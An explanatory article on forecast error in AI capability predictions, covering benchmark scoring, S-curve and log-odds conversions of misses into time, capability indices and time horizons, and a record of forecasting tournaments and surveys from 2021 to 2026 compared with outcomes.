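# Forecast error in AI capability predictions: why some benchmarks arrive early and others late

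## Benchmarks, forecasts and the size of a miss

Forecast error in AI capability prediction is the difference between how well AI systems were predicted to perform by a given date and how well they did. Each prediction gives a score on a named test, a date, and usually a range around the score. Forecasting tournaments, surveys and trend extrapolations have produced many such predictions since 2021, and enough of the dates have passed to compare forecasts with outcomes. AI systems reached most scores sooner than the median forecaster expected, though they reached some later. Forecasts of AI's effects outside the laboratory, such as company revenue and public concern, were too high in some cases and too low in others.

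Forecasters usually predict scores on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) notes that designers often mean the tasks to represent real-world use. Most scores are the share of tasks a system gets right. OSWorld, for instance, has 361 small computer chores, such as adding page numbers to a document, so each one is worth a little over a quarter of a percentage point. RE-Bench, a set of seven open-ended machine-learning problems, instead uses a scale on which 0 is the performance of the starting code and 1 is that of human experts, and a system can score above 1. *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, an article from Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI, puts the theoretical maximum at about 1.82, but some forecasters predicted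 scores higher than that.

Most forecasts concern the best score any system has reached so far. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) tracks this running maximum for the major benchmarks from 2020 to 2025 and shows that it passed 90% earlier on some than on others. These differences in timing are more interesting than the rise itself, since a running maximum can never fall.

Benchmarks eventually saturate, meaning that the best systems score so near the maximum that the benchmark no longer separates them. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) compared the gap between the best and fifth-best models with the statistical noise in that gap, and found saturation in 29 of 60 language-model benchmarks. Their index measures how close the top scores are, so it can also be high when all the leading models are stuck at a low score, which they call stagnation. A new kind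 of model can end stagnation, and a forecaster who mistook it for a ceiling will then have predicted far too little progress.

### What a dated forecast contains

Suppose that in January a forecaster predicts the best score on some benchmark at the end of December, giving a median of 60%, a 10th percentile of 45% and a 90th percentile of 78%. The forecaster thinks the score is equally likely to be above or below 60%, with one chance in ten that it is below 45% and one chance in ten that it is above 78%. The range from 45% to 78% is an 80% interval. One outcome outside it proves little, since even with perfect judgement, a fifth of outcomes should fall outside such intervals.

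Published figures usually combine many people's forecasts. In the survey behind AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the aggregate is the median of the forecasters' medians. This is a sensible summary of the central guess, but it discards everyone's intervals, so a very unsure group can produce the same number as a very confident one.

To resolve a forecast, someone has to establish the value to score it against, which can require judgment. The question has to specify a date, an acceptable source and a test procedure. The procedure matters because a score depends on both the model and its scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and manages its work. On Cybench, a set of cybersecurity competition tasks, the score also depends on whether the model gets guidance on the intermediate steps. Epoch AI had to revise one OSWorld resolution from 66.3% to 72.6% after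 publication, and the RE-Bench result it used covered only five of the seven problems. Some respondents to the same survey also relied on an outdated score of 55% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, when OpenAI's o3 model had already reached about 72%.

Resolving forecasting questions remains difficult even with automation. An expert forecaster checked 100 automatically resolved questions for *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) and found four wrong answers. Careful resolution by hand took an average of 13 minutes per question.

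### Score error and calendar error

There are two natural ways to measure how wrong a resolved forecast was. The score error is the outcome minus the forecast, in the benchmark's units. The calendar error is how much earlier or later than forecast AI systems reached a given score.

In an invented example, a forecaster predicts in January that the best score on a benchmark will be 92% at the end of December. The actual best score is 88%, a score error of −4 points, and most people would call that a good forecast. But progress near the top of this benchmark is slow, and no model reaches 92% until the following August. That is a calendar error of eight months on a forecast that looked only twelve months ahead.

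A colleague forecast a score of 30% on a different benchmark for the same date, and the actual score was 50%. That score error is +20 points, five times as large. But scores on the colleague's benchmark were rising by ten points a month, so some model had passed 30% by the end of October. In calendar terms, that was only two months earlier than forecast.

The calendar error matters to anyone who needs a safeguard in place before models reach a certain score. It is also the harder error to obtain, because a late score has still not been reached on the day the question resolves, and its calendar error keeps growing. A record compiled soon after the resolution dates therefore has exact calendar errors for early scores but only lower bounds for late ones.

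### The S-curve

The two errors come apart because scores do not rise in a straight line. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, relate a model's score to its capability with one equation:

score = σ(α(C − D))

Here C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty, both on the same scale, much as chess players and chess puzzles can share one rating system. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and its graph has the shape of a flattened S. When capability equals difficulty, the expected score is 50%. The reasoning behind the shape is simple enough. Scores should rise roughly in line with capability, except where the benchmark is so hard that every model gets 0% or so easy that every model gets 100%, and the S joins those regions smoothly. (The exact shape is an assumption, and critics dispute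 it.)

The slope α depends on how widely the tasks vary in difficulty. If they are all about equally hard, a small gain in capability takes a model from failing most of them to solving most of them, so the curve is steep. *A benchmark is a sensor* describes this as a trade-off for designers, because questions of similar difficulty detect small differences between models but only over a narrow range of capability, while varied questions cover a wide range with more noise.

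Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning problems, with ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles. The two have the same estimated difficulty, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. As capability rises from 140 to 150 on Epoch AI's scale, the expected score on WeirdML rises from 39% to 59%. The expected score on ARC-AGI rises from 25% to 72% over the same ten points because its slope is steeper, so the larger rise doesn't imply faster progress.

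Real benchmarks also have floors and ceilings. Random guessing earns 25% on a four-option multiple-choice test, and faulty questions can keep the top score below 100%. With a floor of 25% and a ceiling of 100%, the midpoint of the curve is 62.5%.

Rearranging the equation gives a more convenient unit:

ln(score / (1 − score)) = α(C − D)

The left-hand side is the log-odds, the logarithm of the success rate divided by the failure rate. Each unit of capability adds the same amount, α, to the log-odds, whatever the current score. If capability grows steadily, the log-odds follow a straight line and the score follows an S-curve.

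The effect on the score is large. Going from 2% to 4% takes a step of 0.71 in log-odds, which roughly doubles the odds of success. The same step does this from other starting points:

| Starting score | Score after one step of 0.71 | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4% | 2 |
| 10% | about 18.5% | 8.5 |
| 50% | about 67% | 17 |
| 90% | about 95% | 5 |

Now suppose that models improve at a steady rate of one such step every three months. Starting from 2%, they reach 15% after nine months, 75% a year later, and 96% nine months after that. Anyone watching the raw scores would see a stall, a sudden surge and another stall.

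The same arithmetic converts errors in score into errors in time. At this pace, a result of 48% against a forecast of 52% is about three weeks late, while a result of 94% against a forecast of 98%, also 4 points low, is nearly five months late.

The conversion is unreliable near the floor. The difference between 1% and 2% is almost a full step, so on a test of 100 problems, solving one more by luck shifts the predicted arrival of every later score by about three months. Ho and colleagues had a similar problem. For the newest and hardest benchmarks, most of their data lay on the flat part of the curve, so their difficulty estimates were very uncertain and, they suspected, too high. A forecaster who overestimates a benchmark's difficulty will predict that scores will rise later than they do.

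### From many benchmarks to one index

A single benchmark can distinguish models only within a limited range of capability, because early models all score near zero on it and later ones all score near the top. Fitting the equation to many benchmarks at once overcomes this limit and yields a capability index, a single number for each model. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Only about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs have scores, but this is enough because models tested on both older and newer benchmarks link the two. The fitting procedure estimates the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce all the scores. It uses no information about release dates or computing power, so any steady trend over time in the index comes from the scores and not from an assumption in the method.

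The scale is arbitrary, because adding ten to every capability and every difficulty would leave all predicted scores unchanged. The best-known version, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), combines 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150, and reports other models relative to those two, with 90% intervals. As with temperatures in Celsius, ratios between ECI scores are not meaningful, so a model at 150 is not 15% more capable than one at 130.

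### Time horizons

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, measures capability in a more familiar unit. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. To estimate it, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. They timed skilled people on most of them, ran the models on the same tasks and fitted a curve to each model's successes:

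probability of success = σ(β(log h − log t))

In this formula, t is the time a task takes a human, h is the model's 50% time horizon and β is a slope. The formula is the same S-curve as before, with the logarithm of the horizon in place of capability and the logarithm of task length in place of difficulty. Difficulty here is measured by timing people, whereas in a capability index it is inferred from the models' own scores. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in early 2025, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of only about 15 minutes.

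The name "time horizon" wrongly suggests that a model with a two-hour horizon works unattended for two hours. When models succeed at a task, they usually finish it several times faster than a human would. The measure also has a ceiling, though it is less obvious than the 100% limit on a benchmark score. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

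Forecasters now predict time horizons directly. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports predictions from a panel that included AI experts and superforecasters (generalists with a proven record of accuracy on short-range questions). A miss in time horizon is easy to convert into months because only the ratio of forecast to outcome matters. If horizons double every seven months, an outcome of four hours against a forecast of eight means progress is seven months behind the forecast, as does an outcome of one hour against a forecast of two.

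### What drives the scores, and what might explain the misses

Explanations of why scores rise also refer to compute and algorithmic progress. Training compute is the amount of calculation used to train a model. Inference compute is the amount a trained model uses to answer a question or carry out a task. More inference compute often raises the score of an unchanged model, so a forecasting question also has to specify it. Algorithmic progress means improvements in method that reach the same performance with less compute. A reasoning model is trained by reinforcement learning (rewarding successful attempts) to work through a problem at length before answering, which uses a great deal of inference compute.

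The forecasting record has three competing explanations. The simplest is that progress followed a trend that forecasters could have extrapolated, but they misjudged it. The second is that the trend itself changed as developers used more compute and began to train reasoning models, so even forecasters who extrapolated correctly from older data would have been wrong. The third is that benchmarks, and the indices built from them, distort the pace of the underlying progress.

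These explanations differ on three questions. The first is whether progress sped up in 2024. If it did not, the explanation that the trend changed loses its best evidence, and if it sped up only on some measures, the measures themselves may be at fault. The second is whether benchmark scores rise together or at different speeds. If a single capability drives them all, differences in difficulty and slope explain why some benchmarks arrive early and others late, and a careful forecaster could have allowed for those differences. If coding or mathematics advances at its own pace, forecasters need more than one trend line. The third is whether benchmark gains carry over to real work. If they carry over only in part, a forecaster can predict every score correctly and still be badly wrong about what AI will do in the world.

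## What was forecast and what happened, 2021 to 2026

Much of the public record of dated, numerical AI forecasts comes from seven exercises. The participants included professional forecasters, AI researchers, newsletter readers and the people who wrote a single detailed scenario. Their forecasts looked ahead from six months to three decades.

### Early tournaments

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt's machine-learning research group opened a contest on Hypermind, a platform that pays professional forecasters for accuracy. The group asked forecasters to predict the best score on four benchmarks as of 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. MATH consists of competition problems for secondary-school students, and MMLU is a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. The other two benchmarks test vision. Models classify small pictures altered to fool them in adversarial CIFAR-10, and recognise actions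 in short videos in Something-Something v2.

When the contest opened, the best MATH score was 6.9%. The forecasters predicted 12.7% for June 2022 and over 50% for June 2025, and Steinhardt found the 2025 figure surprisingly high. The best score in June 2022 was 50.3%, a score error of +37.6 points. The result forecast for 2025 had come about three years early.

The 50.3% result happened to come out on the day the question resolved, so the forecasters' error would have looked smaller if the deadline had been a day earlier. But Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 for a separate forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a strong record and a particular interest in AI. Samotsvety gave only about a one-in-four chance of a score above 50.3% by 2026, four years after that result.

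On MMLU, the forecasters predicted 57.1% and the best model scored about 68%. This result and the MATH result were both in the far tail of the forecasters' combined distribution. Hypermind's software limited how wide a distribution forecasters could enter. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, thought a looser limit might have brought the MMLU result inside the 90% interval, but not the MATH result.

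The vision forecasts were closer. The score on Something-Something v2 was somewhat above the predicted 73.0%, while the score on adversarial CIFAR-10 was somewhat below the predicted 70.4%. Models improved faster than the forecasters expected at mathematics, general knowledge and video, but their robustness to adversarial images improved more slowly than expected.

Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, had commissioned a broader set of questions in 2019 from Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, reviewed the 69 of 111 questions that had clear answers by June 2023. These covered benchmark scores, computing hardware, the number of new papers in various subfields, and economic indicators such as the market value of technology companies.

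Prieto checked for bias by calculating, for each question, the probability that the final combined forecast had put on a result at or below the actual one. Without bias, these values should spread evenly between 0 and 1. If most are high, outcomes tended to exceed the forecasts. A standard statistical test found no bias across all 69 questions, but this was because two opposite biases cancelled out. Benchmark scores tended to exceed the forecasts, while figures for hardware and papers tended to fall short. Economic indicators also fell slightly short, but chance could explain the difference.

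The overestimated questions may have had little to do with the pace of AI. One hardware measure was the total computing power of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, most of which run scientific simulations, and some of the fastest have no graphics processors. The number of papers published in a given six months depends partly on conference deadlines. The forecasts were still badly miscalibrated. Outcomes below the median forecast were more likely to fall under the 10th percentile than between the 10th and the 50th. With good calibration, four times as many would fall between the 10th and the 50th as under the 10th.

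The tournament's forecasts were also rather uninformative overall. About 70% of them beat a forecaster who treated every value in the permitted range as equally likely. On a scale where that forecaster scores zero, they averaged 0.70, compared with 2.17 for numerical questions on Metaculus as a whole. Prieto found no sign that accuracy fell on questions with longer horizons.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers a third contest, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. From June to October 2022 the institute asked 169 people about AI, climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 80 of them were superforecasters and 89 were experts, and they could revise their forecasts until 31 October, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had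 answers. Four of these concerned AI performance: MATH, MMLU, QuALITY (a reading test with long passages) and the year in which an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The two groups had given these probabilities to what then happened:

| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score reached | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score reached | 25% | 7.2% |
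| QuALITY score reached | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

All four results came from language models, so they are closer to one surprise than to four independent ones. Still, the experts considered that surprise two and a half times as likely as the superforecasters did.

Yet *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. This may be because the experts did worse on the climate questions, where both groups expected too much progress but the experts overestimated it more. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, against median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, against forecasts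 of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. In both fields, the experts expected more progress in their own technology than the superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate. Their lead on the AI questions is therefore weak evidence that they understood AI better.

Neither superforecasters nor experts individually beat two mechanical rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. Many of the questions suited these rules because they concerned unlikely events or slow-moving quantities. The median of all forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than the typical individual, but still did not beat trend extrapolation.

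### The survey for 2025

The most accurate benchmark forecasts came from a survey that AI Digest, a website about AI trends, ran around the start of 2025. It drew 421 respondents, mostly through social media and the site's newsletter. According to Epoch AI, 73% of them said they had professional or academic experience of AI, though most of those had five years or less. Half expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than humans, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome.

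Forecasters predicted the best scores at the end of 2025 on five benchmarks. On RE-Bench, their median forecast was 1.1 and the best score was 1.13. On FrontierMath, a set of several hundred very hard mathematics problems with answers a computer can check, their median forecast was 40% and the best score was 40.7%. They were 20 points too low on Cybench (62% forecast, 82% actual) and 12.6 points too low on OSWorld. They were 7.1 points too high on SWE-bench Verified (88% forecast, 80.9% actual).

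In log-odds, OSWorld exceeded the forecast by 0.57 and SWE-bench Verified fell short by 0.55, so the two errors were about equally large. The SWE-bench error looks smaller in percentage points only because it occurred nearer the top of the scale. The Cybench error was 1.03 in log-odds, almost twice as large as either.

The FrontierMath forecast was also accurate partly by chance. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, and the best reported score on the benchmark jumped from 2% to about 25%. The median forecast was around 30% below the eventual result among respondents who answered before the announcement, and around 10% above it among those who answered afterwards. The combined median fell between the two and almost exactly matched the result, although neither group was that accurate.

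Respondents could also give 80% intervals, but fewer than half did so on any given question. The result fell within 87% of these intervals on SWE-bench Verified, 76.5% on FrontierMath and 70% on Cybench. These respectable rates don't establish that the respondents were well calibrated, because everyone who answered a question was forecasting the same outcome. The 146 intervals on SWE-bench Verified therefore amount to a single test of calibration.

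AI Digest also asked whether OpenAI would raise its official ratings of four risks from its models. Respondents gave a 60% chance for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy (a model's ability to act without human direction), and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. OpenAI raised all three ratings. The fourth question, on persuasion, had no answer because OpenAI dropped the category.

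The combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was almost double the median forecast. Respondents overestimated how much public concern would grow. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem by the end of the year, but the share rose only from about 0.4% to about 0.6%.

Forecasters who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted higher scores on the five benchmarks than those who expected it later. Although most of the misses were too low, the forecasts from the first group were slightly less accurate, by a margin small enough to be chance.

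### A standing panel

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute began surveying a larger group, known as LEAP, every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the survey's design. The panel includes computer scientists, economists, people in the AI industry, policy researchers, superforecasters and members of the public. The panel's benchmark forecasts soon proved inaccurate.

The clearest case is LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of competitive programming problems. Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked panellists to forecast the best score on the benchmark's hard problems. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% at the end of 2030, according to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. The institute soon reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had scored 33%, about five years ahead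 of the forecast.

Scores on this benchmark are noisy. The hard set had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 had solved five, so one more solution adds almost seven points. The organisers also replace the problems over time, so a later model could score lower on a new set. However, the institute will count the best score reached, so the forecast for 2026 was already at least 19 points too low a year before its date. Not all of the panel's forecasts were low, as a quarter of the superforecasters had predicted 60% or more by 2030.

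*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares several of the panel's forecasts, including Todd's own, with events up to October 2026. Benjamin Todd writes about AI and sits on the panel. The comparison gives a still higher best score of 53% for LiveCodeBench Pro at the end of 2025. Todd had forecast 23% for the end of 2026, well above the average forecast of experts, superforecasters or the public.

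The error on FrontierMath was even larger. In August 2025 Todd forecast a best score of 32% for the end of 2026 and 97% for 2030, and most panellists were less optimistic. The best score was already 40% at the end of 2025 and reached 94% in September 2026, though on a revised version of the benchmark. Todd estimates that this result came more than three years early. In log-odds, the gap between 32% and 94% is 3.5, compared with 1.9 for the 2022 error on MATH.

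Most of the LEAP panel expected a lower FrontierMath score for the end of 2026 than the 40% that respondents to the AI Digest survey had predicted for the end of 2025, even though the panel made its forecasts months later and with more evidence. Recruitment may explain some of the difference, since the AI Digest respondents had volunteered for a survey about rapid AI progress, while the institute recruited its panel for breadth.

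The panel also predicted METR's 80% time horizon for the end of 2026, in a survey that the Forecasting Research Institute opened on 20 April that year. The longest horizon measured by then was 1.5 hours. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a measurement of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

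That one result passed the public's forecast and came close to the other two with more than seven months left. Even if horizons had kept doubling only every seven months, they would have reached 3.5 hours about five weeks later. Todd had predicted 6 hours for the end of the year and in October considered this on track. The question stays open until the end of December, but the medians look too low.

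LEAP's forecast of everyday AI use was also too low, but by a smaller margin. Most panellists expected people to use AI on 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%.

### A scenario with dates

Unlike these surveys, AI 2027, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is a story. It follows AI development through 2027, when AI systems in the story take over AI research, and gives numbers for many of the steps. As Todd points out, the story follows the course of events that its authors thought was the single most likely. That course was faster than their median forecast, so they thought that events would probably move more slowly than in the story.

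Progress in 2025 was slower than *AI 2027* had predicted. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded their own numbers in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* and estimated that, overall, progress had been roughly 65% as fast as in the scenario. Lifland's forecast for MATH in 2022 had been far too low, but this time he had helped write one that predicted faster progress than occurred.

SWE-bench Verified scores again rose less than forecast. AI 2027 predicted that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue was slightly higher than predicted, but its valuation reached $500 billion about four months later than predicted.

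The 80% time horizon grew at 104% of the pace of a central trajectory from the authors' model, but at only 66% of the pace in the graph they originally published, which contained an error.

The overall figure also depends on the method of averaging. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* combined the predictions within each category and then averaged the categories, which gave between 58% and 66%. A direct average of the 15 numerical predictions would have given 75%, and their median 84%. Seven of the 15 concerned compute, according to the footnotes, and the authors averaged by category so that compute would not dominate. That choice is reasonable, but it lowers the grade by about as much as the later updates raised it.

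In July the authors added a note that newer data pointed to about 75%. In August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gave a range of 70% to 90%. Some of this rise may not reflect faster progress, because the authors had also dropped some older predictions from the calculation, in particular the mid-2025 benchmark scores, which included the SWE-bench miss. Among the predictions the update still covers, the largest error was about public attention to AI, which barely changed in the survey the authors had chosen. The AI Digest respondents had made the same mistake.

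In the latest assessment, from November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*) calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, a level the scenario reaches five months later. They used METR's estimate that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, with 1.3 to 3 times plausible, and METR's guess that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

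This puts one quantity ahead of the scenario but does not change the scenario's overall grade. The finding rests on a single estimate with a wide range. In August, a closely related measure, how much AI helps research on AI software, had been well behind the scenario's other numbers. The result surprised the authors. Less than three months earlier, the most aggressive of their model-based forecasts had put the chance of a speed-up this large by November at less than 4%. After expecting too much progress in 2025, they were expecting too little by late 2026.

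### Famous open problems

The largest miss concerns mathematical research. According to its *FAQ*, AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers with very similar questions since 2016. In December 2024, more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading conferences took part. According to Todd, their median estimate was that AI would not solve an unsolved mathematical problem of the stature of a Millennium Prize Problem until about 2054. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for each of the seven Millennium Prize Problems.

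AI Impacts published the results in September 2026. That month OpenAI released an AI solution to one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. On 6 October the company announced solutions to more than a hundred other open problems. Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) collected mathematicians' responses from the first days. Tim Santens had thought one of the results "complete science fiction". Roman Sauer was stunned to find a construction from his own papers used in two solutions to seemingly unrelated problems. These reactions came after the event from people who chose to write in, and they don't show what probability anyone would have given beforehand. But they suggest that specialists in mathematics were no better prepared than specialists in AI.

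On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's Claude model. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, limits how far the number of primes can stray from a simple approximation, and many regard it as the most famous open problem in mathematics. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that the proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The next day, independent mathematicians confirmed the proof with several checking programs. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University also announced a stronger solution to the Navier–Stokes problem on 20 November.

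By late November, *Shaping the Future of Mathematics with AI* (Brune and van Erven, 2026) had listed the Erdős unit distance conjecture, two forms of the Navier–Stokes problem and the Riemann hypothesis among the long-standing problems that people had resolved that year with substantial help from AI. The researchers surveyed in December 2024 had expected to wait about 30 years, but they waited less than two.

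The meaning of "solve" is open to some dispute. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Alpöge chose the direction, starting in a simpler setting and then moving to one in which he hoped to combine two ideas, and that Claude made a crucial suggestion near the end. A reader who thinks the AI has to work alone might not count this proof. But 2054 would begin to look like a good estimate only if that objection also held for every other result of 2026 and AI then made no further progress for decades.

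LEAP panellists answered an easier version of the question, about whether AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem or substantially assist in solving one by 2040. The median expert in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* gave this a 60% chance. The top quarter of experts put it at about 81% and the bottom quarter at 30% (Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). The event happened before the 2040 deadline, so this forecast was not wrong in the way that a median of 2054 was, but it implies that most of these experts thought 2026 very unlikely. Todd, who was more optimistic than most of the panel on other questions, had given only a 7% chance to a solution by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, was one of the few people to predict anything like the actual pace. He made his prediction in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus dismissed it as fantasy.

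### Which way the forecasts missed

In the table below, a plus sign means the outcome was higher or earlier than forecast, and a minus sign means it was lower or later. Errors in percentage forecasts are given in percentage points.

| Exercise | Question | Forecast | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypermind, 2021 | MATH, June 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% | +37.6 |
| | MMLU, June 2022 | 57.1% | about 68% | about +11 |
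| | Something-Something v2, June 2022 | 73.0% | somewhat higher | + |
| | Adversarial CIFAR-10, June 2022 | 70.4% | somewhat lower | − |
| Metaculus, from 2019 | Benchmark scores | various | mostly higher | + |
| | Hardware and numbers of papers | various | mostly lower | − |
| Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 2022 | Four AI results by mid-2025 | average chance 24.6% (experts), 9.7% (superforecasters) | all four happened | + |
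| AI Digest, for end of 2025 | RE-Bench | 1.1 | 1.13 | +0.03 |
| | SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 80.9% | −7.1 |
| | Cybench | 62% | 82% | +20 |
| | OSWorld | 60% | 72.6% | +12.6 |
| | FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% | +0.7 |
| | Revenue of three AI companies | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | +$14.4 billion |
| | Americans naming technology as top problem | 2% | about 0.6% | −1.4 |
| LEAP, for end of 2026 | LiveCodeBench Pro (hard) | 14% (median expert) | at least 33% | at least +19 |
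| | FrontierMath | 32% (Todd; most others lower) | 94% by September | +62 |
| | 80% time horizon | 3.4 hours (median expert) | 3.1 hours by May | open, probably + |
| AI 2027 | SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% | −10.5 |
| | Overall pace | 100% | 65% (February), 70–90% (August) | − |
| AI Impacts, 2024 | Famous open problem in mathematics | about 2054 | 2026 | + (about 28 years) |

Most benchmark scores came in above forecast, and the largest underestimates were on tests where models had barely begun to score. The best MATH score was 6.9% when the Hypermind forecasters made their predictions, and the leading models had each solved one hard LiveCodeBench Pro problem out of 15. On SWE-bench Verified, where the best score was already about 72%, both the AI Digest respondents and AI 2027 predicted a larger rise than occurred. On this evidence, forecasters underestimate how fast scores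 leave the bottom of the scale and can overestimate how fast they approach the top. The 2025 FrontierMath forecast is an exception. Scores started low, but the forecast was almost exact because two opposite errors almost cancelled out.

The length of a forecast does not alone explain its error. The AI Digest respondents and the LEAP panellists who answered in late 2025 both forecast about a year ahead. The AI Digest median was within 13 points of the result on four of five benchmarks, while AI systems surpassed the LEAP panel's forecast for LiveCodeBench Pro almost immediately.

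The plus signs represent fewer separate failures than there are rows. The Hypermind contest and the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament both covered MATH and MMLU, and the same advances in language models would have beaten both sets of forecasts. FrontierMath also appears twice. The minus signs on SWE-bench Verified are not independent either, because they come from overlapping periods. The seven exercises therefore provide considerably fewer than seven independent tests of how well people forecast AI.

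Outside the benchmarks, forecasts erred in both directions. Forecasters expected too much from general-purpose computing hardware and overestimated the number of papers and, twice, the level of public concern. They underestimated revenue and, in OpenAI's own ratings, biological and chemical risk.

The differences between the groups of forecasters are smaller than the error they share. In 2022 the experts gave the four AI results higher probabilities than the superforecasters did, but still put each one below 50%. Todd finds a similar order in the more recent record. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts did better, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd estimates that events the leaders predicted within six months took six to 18. The leaders' ranking is the least certain, because it compares their looser public remarks with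 the other groups' forecasts of specific quantities.

Experts and superforecasters have given similar answers to most LEAP questions. Where they disagreed in late 2025, the experts still expected more progress, but by spring 2026 the superforecasters sometimes expected more. The median superforecaster told the Forecasting Research Institute that a model would first complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success in 2028, compared with 2030 for the median expert and 2037 for the median member of the public. Over nine months, the superforecasters' average rating of AI's likely impact by 2040 also rose by 0.39 on a ten-point scale, about twice the experts' increase, while the public's average hardly changed.

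## The view that forecasters failed to follow the trend

The simplest explanation for the misses is that forecasters had the information they needed and used it badly. Jacob Steinhardt makes this case about some of the Hypermind forecasts he commissioned. Epoch AI's review of the 2025 survey supports parts of this explanation with respondents' written reasons, and Todd applies it to himself.

Hypermind's second MMLU forecast is the best example. In July 2022, Steinhardt (2022) estimated in *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023* what a single model with the strengths of two existing ones would score. DeepMind's Chinchilla held the record at 67.5%. Google's Minerva, which had extra training on mathematical and technical text, scored 75.0% on the science and mathematics subjects, compared with Chinchilla's 54.9%. Those subjects make up a third of the test, so the combined model would score about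 74.2% without any new idea. Yet Hypermind's median forecast for June 2023 was 72.5%. Steinhardt wrote at the time that this seemed too low, and the forecasters had another month to read his post before their forecasts closed. The result was 86.4%, far outside the forecasters' distribution (Steinhardt 2023, *AI forecasting two years in*).

### Judging a benchmark by how hard it looks

A few dozen respondents to the 2025 survey explained their forecasts for Cybench, where the median was 20 points too low. Epoch AI found two main reasons: respondents expected the tasks to be hard and did not extrapolate from earlier scores, and they expected companies to keep high scores private. An impression of difficulty does not imply a specific score by a specific date, and Epoch AI could not see how these respondents had turned that impression into a forecast.

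The cautious forecasts for OSWorld had a similar basis. Those respondents thought computer tasks required skill with images, a weakness of language models. But models can do much of the benchmark without using a graphical interface, which probably few people knew at the time. The respondents may have been right about the weakness, but they overestimated how much the benchmark tested it.

Jessica Taylor made a comparable mistake about a puzzle that asked for a twenty-word sequence with certain patterns of repeated words. In a 2023 prediction collected in *2025 in AI predictions*, Taylor thought models might solve that exact puzzle by 2025 but would probably still fail at something similar that people find easy. Taylor later marked the prediction false and attributed the error to underestimating progress, especially from reasoning models.

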